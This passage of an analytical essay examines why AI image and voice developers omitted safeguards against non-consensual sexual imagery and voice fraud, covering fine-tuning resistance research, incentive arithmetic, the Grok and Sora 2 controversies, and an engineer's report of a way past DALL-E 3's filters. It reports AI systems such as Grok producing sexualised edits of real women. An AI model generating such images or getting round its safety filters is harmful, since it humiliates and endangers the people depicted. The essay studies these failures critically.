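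Erasure is easy to undo because it may change a model's output without removing what the model has learned. An image generator processes its input in a series of layers, and the layers before the output can contain information that never reaches it. If those layers still represent Van Gogh's style after erasure, a little fine-tuning is enough to make the model generate it again.

Abdalla and colleagues try to remove the information from the layers as well. Their method, GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on harmless pictures, which preserves the model's general abilities. The other uses harmful pictures and adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

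*L* = −*E* + *βN*

Here *E* is the model's average error when it tries to remove noise from the harmful pictures, *N* is the difference between the activity in its layers and random noise, and *β* sets how much *N* counts. Reducing *L* increases the error and scrambles the layers' representation of the harmful content.

After treating a model with GIFT, the researchers tried to teach it to make sexual images. It still produced noise or failed pictures after 2,500 training steps, although it could learn harmless subjects. A model treated by concept erasure quickly relearned the sexual content. An earlier method of resisting fine-tuning also blocked the sexual content, but it badly damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. GIFT was less effective against artistic styles. After about 600 steps, the model began to reproduce the training pictures, though it could not apply Van Gogh's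 style to a new subject such as a cat.

This result is promising, but the attack was small. The researchers divided only 40 sexual images between the treatment and the attack, and someone building a commercial app could use thousands of images and train for much longer. The method handles one concept at a time, needs a representative set of harmful pictures, and may make the model worse at generating harmless pictures that resemble them. Abdalla and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees protection.

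Explicit NCII needs both a likeness and sexual content, so a developer could use GIFT to suppress the sexual content without having to protect every possible victim's face. That would not prevent pictures of women in bikinis like those Grok made. GIFT's need for examples is a serious problem for CSAM, because a developer can't lawfully collect abuse images to train against and would have to rely on suppressing adult sexual content. The method also appeared three years after Stable Diffusion, so that model's developers could not have used it before release.

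## What did developers gain by releasing without safeguards?

Unlike GIFT, several safeguards that developers left out were already known and fairly cheap, such as filtering with LAION's scores or asking voice-cloning customers for a card number. The usual economic explanation for leaving them out is that a developer bears the cost of a safeguard and of any delay, while most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. A woman whose photograph a stranger has edited wasn't paying for the editing software, so she can't cancel a subscription in protest.

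### What a developer guided by profit would do

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that building a safeguard and postponing the launch would cost a developer $12 million. Without the safeguard, other people would suffer $100 million of expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added together). If the safeguard prevented all of it, the developer and everyone else combined would be $88 million better off.

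The developer compares the safeguard's $12 million cost only with the part of the harm it expects to pay for in damages, fines and settlements. If it expects to pay for 5% of the harm, or $5 million, it saves $7 million by leaving the safeguard out. If it expects to pay for 20%, or $20 million, adding the safeguard is $8 million cheaper. A developer guided by profit therefore adds the safeguard only if it expects to pay for at least 12% of the harm.

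Reputation and user demand move this threshold. In general, the developer acts if

*s* ≥ (*C* + *D* − *R*) / *H*

Here *s* is the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for, *C* is the cost of the safeguard and the delay, and *H* is the harm the safeguard prevents. *D* is the profit the developer would lose from users who dislike the safeguard, and *R* is the business it would lose in a scandal that the safeguard prevents. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

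| Illustrative case | Calculation (in millions) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| The safeguard drives away users worth $8 million in profit | (12 + 8) / 100 | 20% |
| A scandal would cost the developer $5 million in business | (12 − 5) / 100 | 7% |
| A rival would take $10 million in profit during the delay | (12 + 10) / 100 | 22% |
| The safeguard prevents only half the harm | 12 / 50 | 24% |
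| Users leave and a scandal is possible | (12 + 8 − 5) / 100 | 15% |

If a scandal would cost more than $12 million, the original safeguard pays for itself even if no victim ever sues.

Liability changes *s*, the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, but not the threshold. If victims have a one-in-five chance of winning and courts would award half the value of the harm, the developer expects to pay 10%, which is just too little to make it act. Doubling the victims' chances raises the share to 20%, which is enough. Liability has less effect on small companies, because a start-up with $10 million in assets can't pay for more than a tenth of the harm, whatever a court orders.

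In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. A developer that leaves out a $12 million safeguard against $100 million of expected harm fails this test. But the developer pays damages only if victims sue and win, and many victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) don't know who made the images or with which model.

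The example is unrealistic in treating harm as a sum of money, which nobody can calculate for sexual humiliation, and in assuming that developers decide by comparing costs. But it shows what evidence would support the incentive explanation, such as signs that a developer feared delay, valued permissiveness, or gave little weight to people who could not make it pay for harming them.

### Racing to launch

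In late September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. It said that experience with early users had improved its safety systems enough to allow wider access. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a response to competition, because a waiting list drives away more users when they can get a free alternative immediately.

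On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, along with an app that let people share the results in a feed like TikTok's. Meta had opened its own feed of AI-generated video five days earlier. OpenAI's app had a million downloads in less than five days, although it was available only by invitation and only in the United States and Canada.

The app launched with some strong safeguards. Users who wanted to appear in videos had to record themselves as a consent check, and could then choose who was allowed to use their likeness. OpenAI blocked depictions of other living public figures and did not let users animate uploaded photographs of real people. These measures protected private individuals much better than xAI did when it added an editing button to X three months later.

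OpenAI was far more permissive about the dead and about copyrighted characters, which users could depict unless the owner objected. People soon made mocking videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. OpenAI then added restrictions in stages:

- Three days after the launch, Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised copyright owners more control, closer to a system in which they would have to opt in.
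- After 16 days, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same.
- After 20 days, it announced stronger protection for performers, together with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared without his consent.

OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control. It called Cranston's appearance unintentional.

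Those who won these changes included film studios, an estate, talent agencies and a union, all of which could sue OpenAI or damage its relations with Hollywood. This fits the incentive argument, since OpenAI could expect harm to them to hurt its own interests. But OpenAI had protected ordinary living people from the start, even though most of them had no such power. It may have feared another scandal about sexual deepfakes, sincerely wanted to prevent such deepfakes, or both.

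It is also hard to show that competition shortened the safety work. In November 2025, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accused OpenAI of repeatedly rushing unsafe products to market and asked it to withdraw the app. The timing of Meta's launch makes rushing plausible, but this is an inference. Altman's post about copyright documents a more modest commercial motive. He wrote that people were making far more videos than expected and that OpenAI would somehow have to make money from them. The app's immediate value was therefore in attracting users, and each additional video cost OpenAI money.

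### Permissiveness as a selling point

The evidence that a developer saw commercial value in weaker restrictions is strongest for xAI. When xAI launched Grok Imagine in August 2025, an employee promoted the product's ability to "do nudity", according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that Musk later defended the policy, saying Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films. xAI told users in its terms of service that Grok might generate "sexual situations".

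In January 2026, 35 attorneys general from US states and territories told xAI in a letter that it had marketed this permissiveness as a selling point. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) quotes their warning that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". The law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* notes that the letter did not accuse xAI of designing Grok for malicious purposes.

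In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia, two of the states that signed the letter, sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier that year and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build a strategy around sexual content to distinguish Grok from its competitors and make money, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The lawsuit describes Grok as a "lagging product" and says the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win tens of millions of new users. It treats Grok's advertised "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew people could use it for NCII and CSAM. Oregon's attorney general said SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards", as quoted in Thompson's *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick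 Images* (2026).

No court has yet tested these allegations, and advertising a rebellious chatbot is weak evidence that anyone expected it to produce child abuse images. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that explicit images of real people made without consent had no place in Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reported that the company also said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. X said the people who made the images had broken its terms of use.

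xAI's public statements show that it wanted to offer nudity and thought it would appeal to users, but not that it wanted people to undress real women. A product can allow sexual images of invented adults and refuse to sexualise anyone in an uploaded photograph, and in August 2025 xAI did not offer the Spicy setting for uploaded photographs. The demand for lawful sexual content therefore doesn't explain why the public @Grok account fulfilled requests to put strangers in bikinis. A fear of refusing harmless edits might explain it, as might the attention the trend brought. Requests for bikini pictures increased use of the product, but nobody outside the company knows whether that influenced its decisions.

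### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX filed its first public prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May 2026, before selling shares to the public. A prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. But The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that American law requires companies to list risks and that doing so helps protect them from lawsuits. A company may therefore include a risk it considers unlikely.

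SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, says the "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode are intended to give users "greater flexibility and control", but acknowledges that they "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". SpaceX also warned of a backlash from users or advertisers, removal from app stores, and loss of access to some countries, which it said had already happened. A developer would include all of these in *R*, because they can harm it even if no victim wins a case.

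The same prospectus gives limited evidence of the modes' commercial value. SpaceX warned that new regulation could force it to restrict or discontinue features, "including less constrained modes", and could reduce the number of new customers. It did not say how many customers came for those modes or how much they paid. The prospectus also appeared five months after the surge of sexualised images, so it can't show what xAI's managers expected when they launched the editor.

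SpaceX recorded $530 million for all litigation losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate at the end of 2025. It gave no figure for Grok, but some reports have misunderstood the sum, including one in IBTimes UK that described it as earmarked for liabilities tied to Grok. SpaceX's note on the sum also describes many other disputes, including a patent case that X's predecessor Twitter had lost for $172 million with interest, and a European fine of €120 million over X's blue checkmark and other matters. The first Grok lawsuit listed in the note did not begin until 23 January 2026.

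By August 2026 the total had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift (2026) explained in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that it still covered disputes ranging from privacy and content moderation to patents. Readers cannot tell from either total how much SpaceX expects to pay the women whose pictures Grok altered.

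Even $530 million would have been only about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation the company hoped for. But a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard should compare the expected bill with the cost of the safeguard, not with the company's value. Testing the editor and blocking sexualised edits would probably have cost far less than $530 million, so if xAI had expected to pay anything like that for Grok, it would have had a strong financial reason to act before the launch.

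The lawsuits could make it less profitable to release later products without safeguards. The plaintiffs in two proposed class actions want compensation and punitive damages, which can exceed the harm to the victims. Oregon and Virginia also want the company to give up any illegal profits. Such an order would remove the gain from leaving out a safeguard even if the court could not estimate the harm in dollars.

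### A warning inside Microsoft

A company may also underestimate harm because the employees who notice it can't stop a product. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had been using his own time to test its image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In early December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards, and Microsoft told him to take it up with OpenAI. When he got no satisfactory answer, he published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

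In late January 2024, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. 404 Media reported that people had used Microsoft's Designer to make such images. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but strengthened the tool's safeguards. Jones then wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, arguing that the companies had known of the weakness and that the abuse was predictable.

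Microsoft and OpenAI disputed that account, saying that the technique Jones had reported did not get past their safety systems. It is unclear whether the people who made the Swift images used the same technique, so acting on his report might not have prevented the images.

In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, saying he had spent three months urging the company to withdraw the image tool until it had better safeguards. He had found that it could add sexualised women to pictures when the prompt had nothing to do with sex. By his account, reported by CNBC, he learned in meetings that the team received more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day, dealt only with the worst problems, and lacked the resources to investigate the rest. Fixing everything would have required a large investment in new protections or retraining.

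If that is accurate, Microsoft knew that more safety work was needed and chose not to fund all of it while the product stayed on sale. Microsoft replied that it had proper channels for employees' concerns and appreciated their efforts to test its technology. Within days of CNBC's story, it blocked some of the prompts that Jones had criticised, which three months of internal complaints had not persuaded it to do. One would expect that response if reputation mattered more to the decision than harm to outsiders.

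Jones was not on the safety staff, and a manager from another part of a large company would not normally have the power to withdraw a product. His case is better evidence of how Microsoft treated an unwelcome warning than of how much authority its safety teams had.

### Who earns money from undressing people?

Some businesses sell the abuse itself. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 websites that undress people in photographs. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Indicator estimated from traffic and prices that 18 of them had earned a combined $2.6 million to $18.4 million in six months. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how many visitors pay.

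Phone apps may earn more. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified about 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people. The apps had earned about $117 million in total since their release. That figure overstates the income from abuse, perhaps greatly, because it includes general image editors and face-swapping apps that people also use for other purposes. Apple and Google usually take a commission on sales in their stores. Both removed some of the apps after the watchdog contacted them.

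Little of the money from undressing apps reaches the developers of the underlying models. A company that publishes free weights receives nothing when someone else builds such an app around them, so it is misleading to say that open developers profit from abuse. They may well profit from omitting safeguards, because they avoid the cost of building them and their models may become more popular.

The same is largely true of the companies that serve these websites. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and that 54 let customers sign in through Google. Amazon and Google said their terms prohibited illegal or harmful uses and that they acted on violations. Even if Amazon had received every dollar of the highest annual estimate, that would have been less than 0.01% of its 2024 sales. Amazon more likely kept these customers because finding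 them takes work and nobody penalized it for failing to.

### Cases that fit badly

Several developers gave up possible revenue by holding products back. Google did not release Imagen in 2022, and OpenAI and Microsoft limited access to their voice-cloning systems. These decisions are consistent with the argument, since these large companies could afford to wait and had valuable reputations to protect. But size alone doesn't explain which products a company holds back, because Microsoft withheld a voice model and kept its image generator available over Jones's objections. Postponing a launch may be easier than withdrawing a product that people already use.

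Free releases are harder to explain by profit. The Munich researchers behind Stable Diffusion, the student who published voice-cloning code with his thesis, and the volunteers who wrote face-swapping software were not trying to sell anything. They could gain citations, a job (as the student did), or the respect of other programmers. Counting all of these as profit would make the explanation fit, but it would also make it nearly impossible to disprove, since almost anyone who publishes something gains from it in some way.

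Part of the argument applies even to volunteers with no profit motive. A volunteer who adds a filter has to build it and deal with complaints, but the harm from leaving it out falls on strangers. A small inconvenience can outweigh a large harm to someone else when the person deciding never meets the victim or faces any consequences. That would explain the missing safeguards. If so, volunteers should act when they face consequences themselves, as the leaders of the face-swapping project did after Google dropped it from search results.

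Other developers adopted safeguards that users disliked. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 without a court order and faced a backlash. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the decision, but this is an inference, and the company's chief executive defended the filtering on other grounds. Users also complained when xAI tightened restrictions on Grok, IBTimes UK reported. Regulators in several countries were already investigating xAI by then, so legal or regulatory pressure is a much more plausible explanation for its decision than for Stability AI's.

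Incentives also can't fully explain why companies in similar positions made different choices. OpenAI and xAI both sold chatbots, competed for the same users and faced much the same laws, yet in January 2026 ChatGPT refused edits that Grok performed. Grok was the smaller product and had more to gain from standing out, but the companies may also have expected different amounts of harm. xAI had rated the risk of sexualised deepfakes as low. In the illustrative example, a developer that expected $10 million of harm instead of $100 million would find the $12 million safeguard too expensive even if it had to pay for all the harm.

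## How much could anyone have foreseen?

xAI may have sincerely believed that the risk was low. Developers have respectable reasons for getting such forecasts wrong. Nobody can observe the effects of a technology before people use it, and large models have surprised even the people who train them. Some misuses also depend on a second tool that nobody has invented yet, and most warnings may come to nothing.

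### Why early forecasts go wrong

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to know. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Releasing a model's weights makes the dilemma worse, because the developer gives up control before ordinary users have tried the model. Hosting the model eases the dilemma, because the developer can still change it after seeing how people use it. The dilemma is therefore a better excuse for the developers of Stable Diffusion than for xAI, which hosted its model, although Stable Diffusion's developers could have done the same.

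In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues explain why the effects of generative models may be especially hard to predict. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, and one of them, Jack Clark, had defended the GPT-2 delay at OpenAI.

Overall performance is predictable. A text generator's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If a developer increases the model's size, the training data and the computing power together, the loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

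*L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, and *a* and *b* are constants that the developer can estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computing power would reduce the loss by about 11%. A company can therefore invest in a larger model with some confidence that it will be better.

Particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day.

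A model's improvement may look sudden partly because of how its answers are scored. Suppose an answer has three digits and counts only if all three are right. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time, independently of the others, scores 0.8%. At 93% per digit, it scores 80%. A developer who measured accuracy on each digit would have seen the improvement coming.

Developers may also overlook an ability because nobody has tried it. To demonstrate this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that critics consider racially biased. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language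 Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), similarly explains that malicious uses are hard to anticipate because people often use a model for something its developers never intended.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could list every misuse of a text generator, but they are much weaker excuses for failing to foresee sexual images and cloned voices. An image generator learns to draw naked people from pictures of naked people, which is why OpenAI removed such pictures before training DALL-E 2. Copying a voice is the advertised purpose of a voice-cloning service. Once someone has named a misuse, the developer can usually test for it, or for a lawful substitute, as Ganguli and colleagues did with reoffending.

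### When separate tools combine

Some tools also become dangerous only when someone combines them with others. Making sexual images of private people with Stable Diffusion, for example, also required photographs from social media and a fine-tuning technique that came out a month after the model. Hawkins and colleagues attribute part of the growth in open image models to cheap fine-tuning.

Nobody can study every combination of tools in advance. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each tool may belong to a different organisation. The developer of one tool can truthfully say that it does little harm by itself.

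A developer can start from a harm and work out what an abuser would need. To make a sexual image of a classmate with a general image generator, someone needs a photograph, a model that has learned sexual content, a computer that can run it, and a way to teach the model the classmate's face. The release of Stable Diffusion supplied the model, and many people had the photograph and the computer. Only an easy way to teach the face was missing. Fine-tuning had already restored GLIDE's ability to draw people, so it was reasonable to expect that someone would find a way, even if the particular technique may have been a surprise. The developers could also have left sexual content out of the training data without knowing which technique would come next.

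### Forty warnings

Suppose a developer receives 40 warnings, four of which will prove true, but cannot tell which four. Acting on each warning takes one unit of resources, so acting on all of them takes 40.

| Saved by averting each true harm | Total saved | Cost of acting on all 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 4 × 15 = 60 | 40 | Gain of 20, so act on all |
| 8 units | 4 × 8 = 32 | 40 | Loss of 8, so act on none |

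Only one warning in ten is true, so the developer breaks even at 10 units. Below that, even a developer that cared as much about strangers as about its own profits would ignore all 40 warnings, and four harms would follow. Someone who later found the four true warnings might call the developer reckless without noticing the 36 false ones.

This defence works only if the developer must treat all the warnings alike. Suppose instead that a quick check costs 0.2 units per warning and lets the developer dismiss half of the 36 false ones. The checks cost 8 units in total, and acting on the remaining 22 warnings costs 22. Preventing each of the 4 true harms saves 8 units, so the developer gains 2 units instead of losing 8.

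The defence fails completely when a misuse is already happening, because the warning then describes existing harm instead of predicting it. The developer spends 1 unit on a safeguard to prevent 8 units of harm, and none of that spending is wasted on false alarms. Even a safeguard that prevented only a quarter of the harm would save 2 units. People were already making sexual deepfakes in December 2017, nearly five years before Stable Diffusion was released.

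The developer can still argue that the marginal risk of its own release is less than 8 units of harm, but it can't also claim that the misuse was unforeseeable.

The 40-warnings defence is stronger for GPT-2. In February 2019 nobody had shown that machine-written text was deceiving people on a large scale, and OpenAI could not know which of its four predicted misuses would matter. Voice fraud falls in between, because the warnings came early but the best-known case of 2019 was unconfirmed.

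### Kind, date, scale, route and victims

People can foresee a misuse without knowing when, how or how often it will occur, or who the victims will be. The table gives grades for early warnings, mostly from 2016 to 2020, on each of these points.

| What people needed to foresee | NCII | Voice fraud | Deceptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of misuse | Yes, it was already happening | Yes | Yes |
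| Date | Only roughly | Fairly well | Too early |
| Scale | No | Still unknown | Too high for elections |
| Route | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Victims | Women, yes; children, mostly no | Yes, by 2020 | Only in general terms |

The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI covered about the next five years, and ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service one month before that period ended. For sexual images, Cole gave no date and wrote only that the technology would soon be easy to use. Misuse of text models came later than feared. OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2 and did not describe an influence campaign as high-impact until October 2026.

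The scale of misuse was the hardest thing to predict. Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos nearly doubled in about seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about 12 million by the end of 2025. The trend was too short to extrapolate reliably over six years, but it showed that the number could become very large. xAI had more recent information and still expected only periodic abuse.

The way generated speech could be used for fraud was clear early on. *Glow-TTS*, a paper on speech generation, warned in May 2020 that people might commit fraud by imitating the voices of someone's friends or family, which is almost exactly how the later family emergency scams worked. For sexual images, people foresaw face-swapping and undressing software, but not a chatbot that would post the result beneath a woman's own photograph. That possibility became obvious only with Grok in May 2025.

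Early warnings about sexual images focused more on women than on teenagers. Hawkins and colleagues cite a British finding that 13% of teenagers have experienced a sexually explicit deepfake image, though "experienced" may include seeing one of someone else.

Participants in a workshop on GPT-3 asked how cheap and easy it would be to misuse language models compared with other ways of achieving the same goal. This was a better question than most forecasts about text asked, though the workshop's report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), left it open. Cheap conventional fakes were later one reason AI mattered less than expected in the 2024 elections. The participants also expected language models to change how students write essays, nearly two years before ChatGPT.

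A developer doesn't need all five kinds of foresight to choose a safeguard. A consent check protects a person's voice whether the fraud begins in 2020 or 2025, and blocking sexualised edits of real people works for ten requests or ten million. The route of misuse matters more, because filtering the training data doesn't stop users from training the model on someone's face later. Scale mainly affects how much a safeguard is worth, so a poor forecast of scale could explain why a developer spent too little, but it is a weak explanation for omitting a cheap safeguard.

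### What researchers wrote when they had to

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. The requirement was a rare test of what researchers could foresee when asked.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. The longest, in the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words. Statements in computer vision, which includes much of the work on images, averaged 166 words, while those on language averaged 223 even without GPT-3's. Positive words were more common than negative ones, although counting words is a crude way to measure attitude. In a small survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statements.

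*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a random sample of 300 broader impact statements. Of these, 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy, and 6% effects on the media, especially misinformation and deepfakes. Most of the papers had nothing to do with generating media, so the 6% is not a measure of failure. But sexual abuse is not among the eleven types of impact reported. Only 10% of statements mentioned when an effect might occur, usually in terms no more precise than "immediate" or "long-term".

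The papers closest to the later products are more informative. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which helped establish the method behind modern image generators, repeated the familiar worry about politics, giving fake pictures of prominent people for political purposes as its example of misuse. *A Spectral Energy Distance for Parallel Speech Synthesis* (2020), a Google paper, identified the central problem of consent when it said that someone could adapt such technology to fake a person's voice without permission.

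By 2022 the image researchers had a better warning. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the method behind Stable Diffusion. The version of April 2022, four months before the model's public release, calls deepfakes a common problem and adds that "women in particular are disproportionately affected". It also lists as a benefit that cheaper models could give more people access to the technology. The paper cites a law article on deepfakes with "Sex, lies, and videotape" in its title, though it doesn't explicitly mention sexual abuse. Some of Stable Diffusion's developers therefore knew who the likely victims were.

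*DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, confirmed the concern within two months of the model's release. It found prompts that put female celebrities in sexual contexts, which it said could count as non-consensual pornography.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement in 2021 with a checklist that covers whether authors have discussed negative effects. *UltraDiff* (October 2026), a paper on image generation, reproduces the guidance, which still gives deepfakes for disinformation as its example of a harm from better generative models. Under the guidance, authors needn't mention deepfakes if they have only found a general way to train neural networks faster. This is reasonable for each paper, but it means that nobody has to consider the combined effect of several general improvements.

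Outside conferences that required a statement, many researchers wrote nothing about harm. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) reviewed 171 papers on generating sound from the five years before February 2023. About 65% mentioned a benefit to society, but only 16 papers, or 9%, mentioned any possible harm. Many concerned music, where impersonation is a less obvious risk, so the share might be higher for speech alone. The few that discussed harm raised fraud and deepfakes. Some researchers had therefore thought of these risks, but most either didn't think it was their job to write about them or didn't think about them at all.

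Developers who foresee similar misuse can still make different decisions about release. In May 2022, *Guided-TTS 2* presented a model that could copy a voice from ten seconds of speech, and predicted that people would misuse it for telephone fraud. The developers withheld their code for that reason, eight months before ElevenLabs opened its service. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* named much the same risk in 2026, but its developers published the model.

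### Who was not asked

The model builders who took part in the NeurIPS exercise were not a cross-section of the people models affect. Ashurst and colleagues found that 67% of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three papers, or 0.2%, had one at an African institution. In 2025, people in Kenya were among the first to complain publicly that Grok was undressing women. Including more African researchers might not have produced that warning, but a narrow group is more likely to miss how people elsewhere will use a product.

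Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the conference did not require authors to consult the communities their work might harm. For NCII, those communities would include women who had already suffered it and teenagers, who know better than most researchers what happens at school.

Some researchers have asked a wider range of people. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) collected short stories about how generative AI might affect the news business from people with different roles in it, including journalists and technology developers. Some characters spread false news deliberately, while others failed to anticipate a malfunction or used AI because their employer was short of money. This variety is useful because official lists of misuse tend to concentrate on malicious people. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), members of the public wrote stories about personal chatbots, and the effects they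 imagined differed with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. A developer that asks only enthusiasts will therefore get a different list of effects from one that asks a broader group.

Language models can also list harms. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) trained small models on harms described in AI coverage from 266 news sites in 30 countries. One of them, Mistral-7B, produced lists about as coherent, specific, relevant and plausible as those from a much larger model. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) combines stories written by a language model with ordinary people's judgements to estimate how a new rule might change a harm.

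These studies show which harms people and models can imagine and whether those harms seem plausible. They don't measure how often the forecasts come true, so a developer cannot use them to choose which 4 of 40 warnings to act on. A model trained on news reports also learns mainly about harms that journalists already know, though that would have been enough to foresee sexual deepfakes and voice fraud.

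### The danger of hindsight

Anyone who studies past warnings already knows which ones came true, and this can make those warnings seem more convincing than they were. In the classic experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read no outcome, while others read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

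Reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one comparison, students who had read of a British victory put its probability at 57%, compared with 34% among those given no outcome. The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory, for example, gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution.

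Fischhoff told students to answer as if they had not read the outcome, but this hardly reduced the effect, which still averaged 9.2 points. In a related study, people remembered their forecasts of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union as more accurate than they had been. Later memories are therefore weak evidence of what a developer expected or whether a critic warned it.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to replicate the work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, so the effect may be less reliable than the original experiments suggested. The successful replication repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, which a historian of AI misuse also has to do.

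Dated documents, such as Cole's December 2017 article, reduce the problem because they preserve what people wrote before they knew the outcome. Researchers often revise their papers, so each sentence has to be dated separately. This is why it matters that the remark about women and deepfakes was in the April 2022 version of the paper behind Stable Diffusion.

Searching documents is still biased, because someone who starts with a scandal and looks for people who predicted it will nearly always find a few. One remedy is to read each forecast in full, including what it got wrong or neglected. The 2018 report on malicious uses looks prescient about voices, but it has only one paragraph on sexual deepfakes. Another remedy is to examine every document of a certain type, as the studies of NeurIPS statements and audio papers did, so that papers that don't mention misuse are counted along with those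 that do.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, made a similar point about the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. After a disaster, the signals that pointed to it seem clear, but beforehand they are mixed with many others that point elsewhere. This is a fair description of the early fears about GPT-2, but not of sexual deepfakes in 2022, when the abuse was already public.

A developer's own records from before the release are the strongest protection against hindsight. Nanayakkara and colleagues use the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence, which is failing to foresee and reduce an unreasonable risk, and recklessness, which is knowingly going ahead despite one. xAI had recognised this kind of harm in its privacy assessment, so the charge against the company is closer to recklessness, unless its low estimate of the risk was reasonable at the time.

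## What has made developers add safeguards?

xAI recognised the danger of sexualised deepfakes in its own risk assessment and launched its image editor anyway, so knowing about a misuse doesn't guarantee that a developer will prevent it. Some developers have added safeguards later. ElevenLabs restricted voice cloning within days of the first reports of abuse, and Microsoft blocked some prompts soon after CNBC wrote about them. Bad publicity can work quickly, but only once the harm has happened, and a company may do no more than it takes to end the bad press. Payment companies, voluntary pledges, new laws and lawsuits could put steadier pressure on developers, though the evidence that they have done so is uneven.

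### Payment companies

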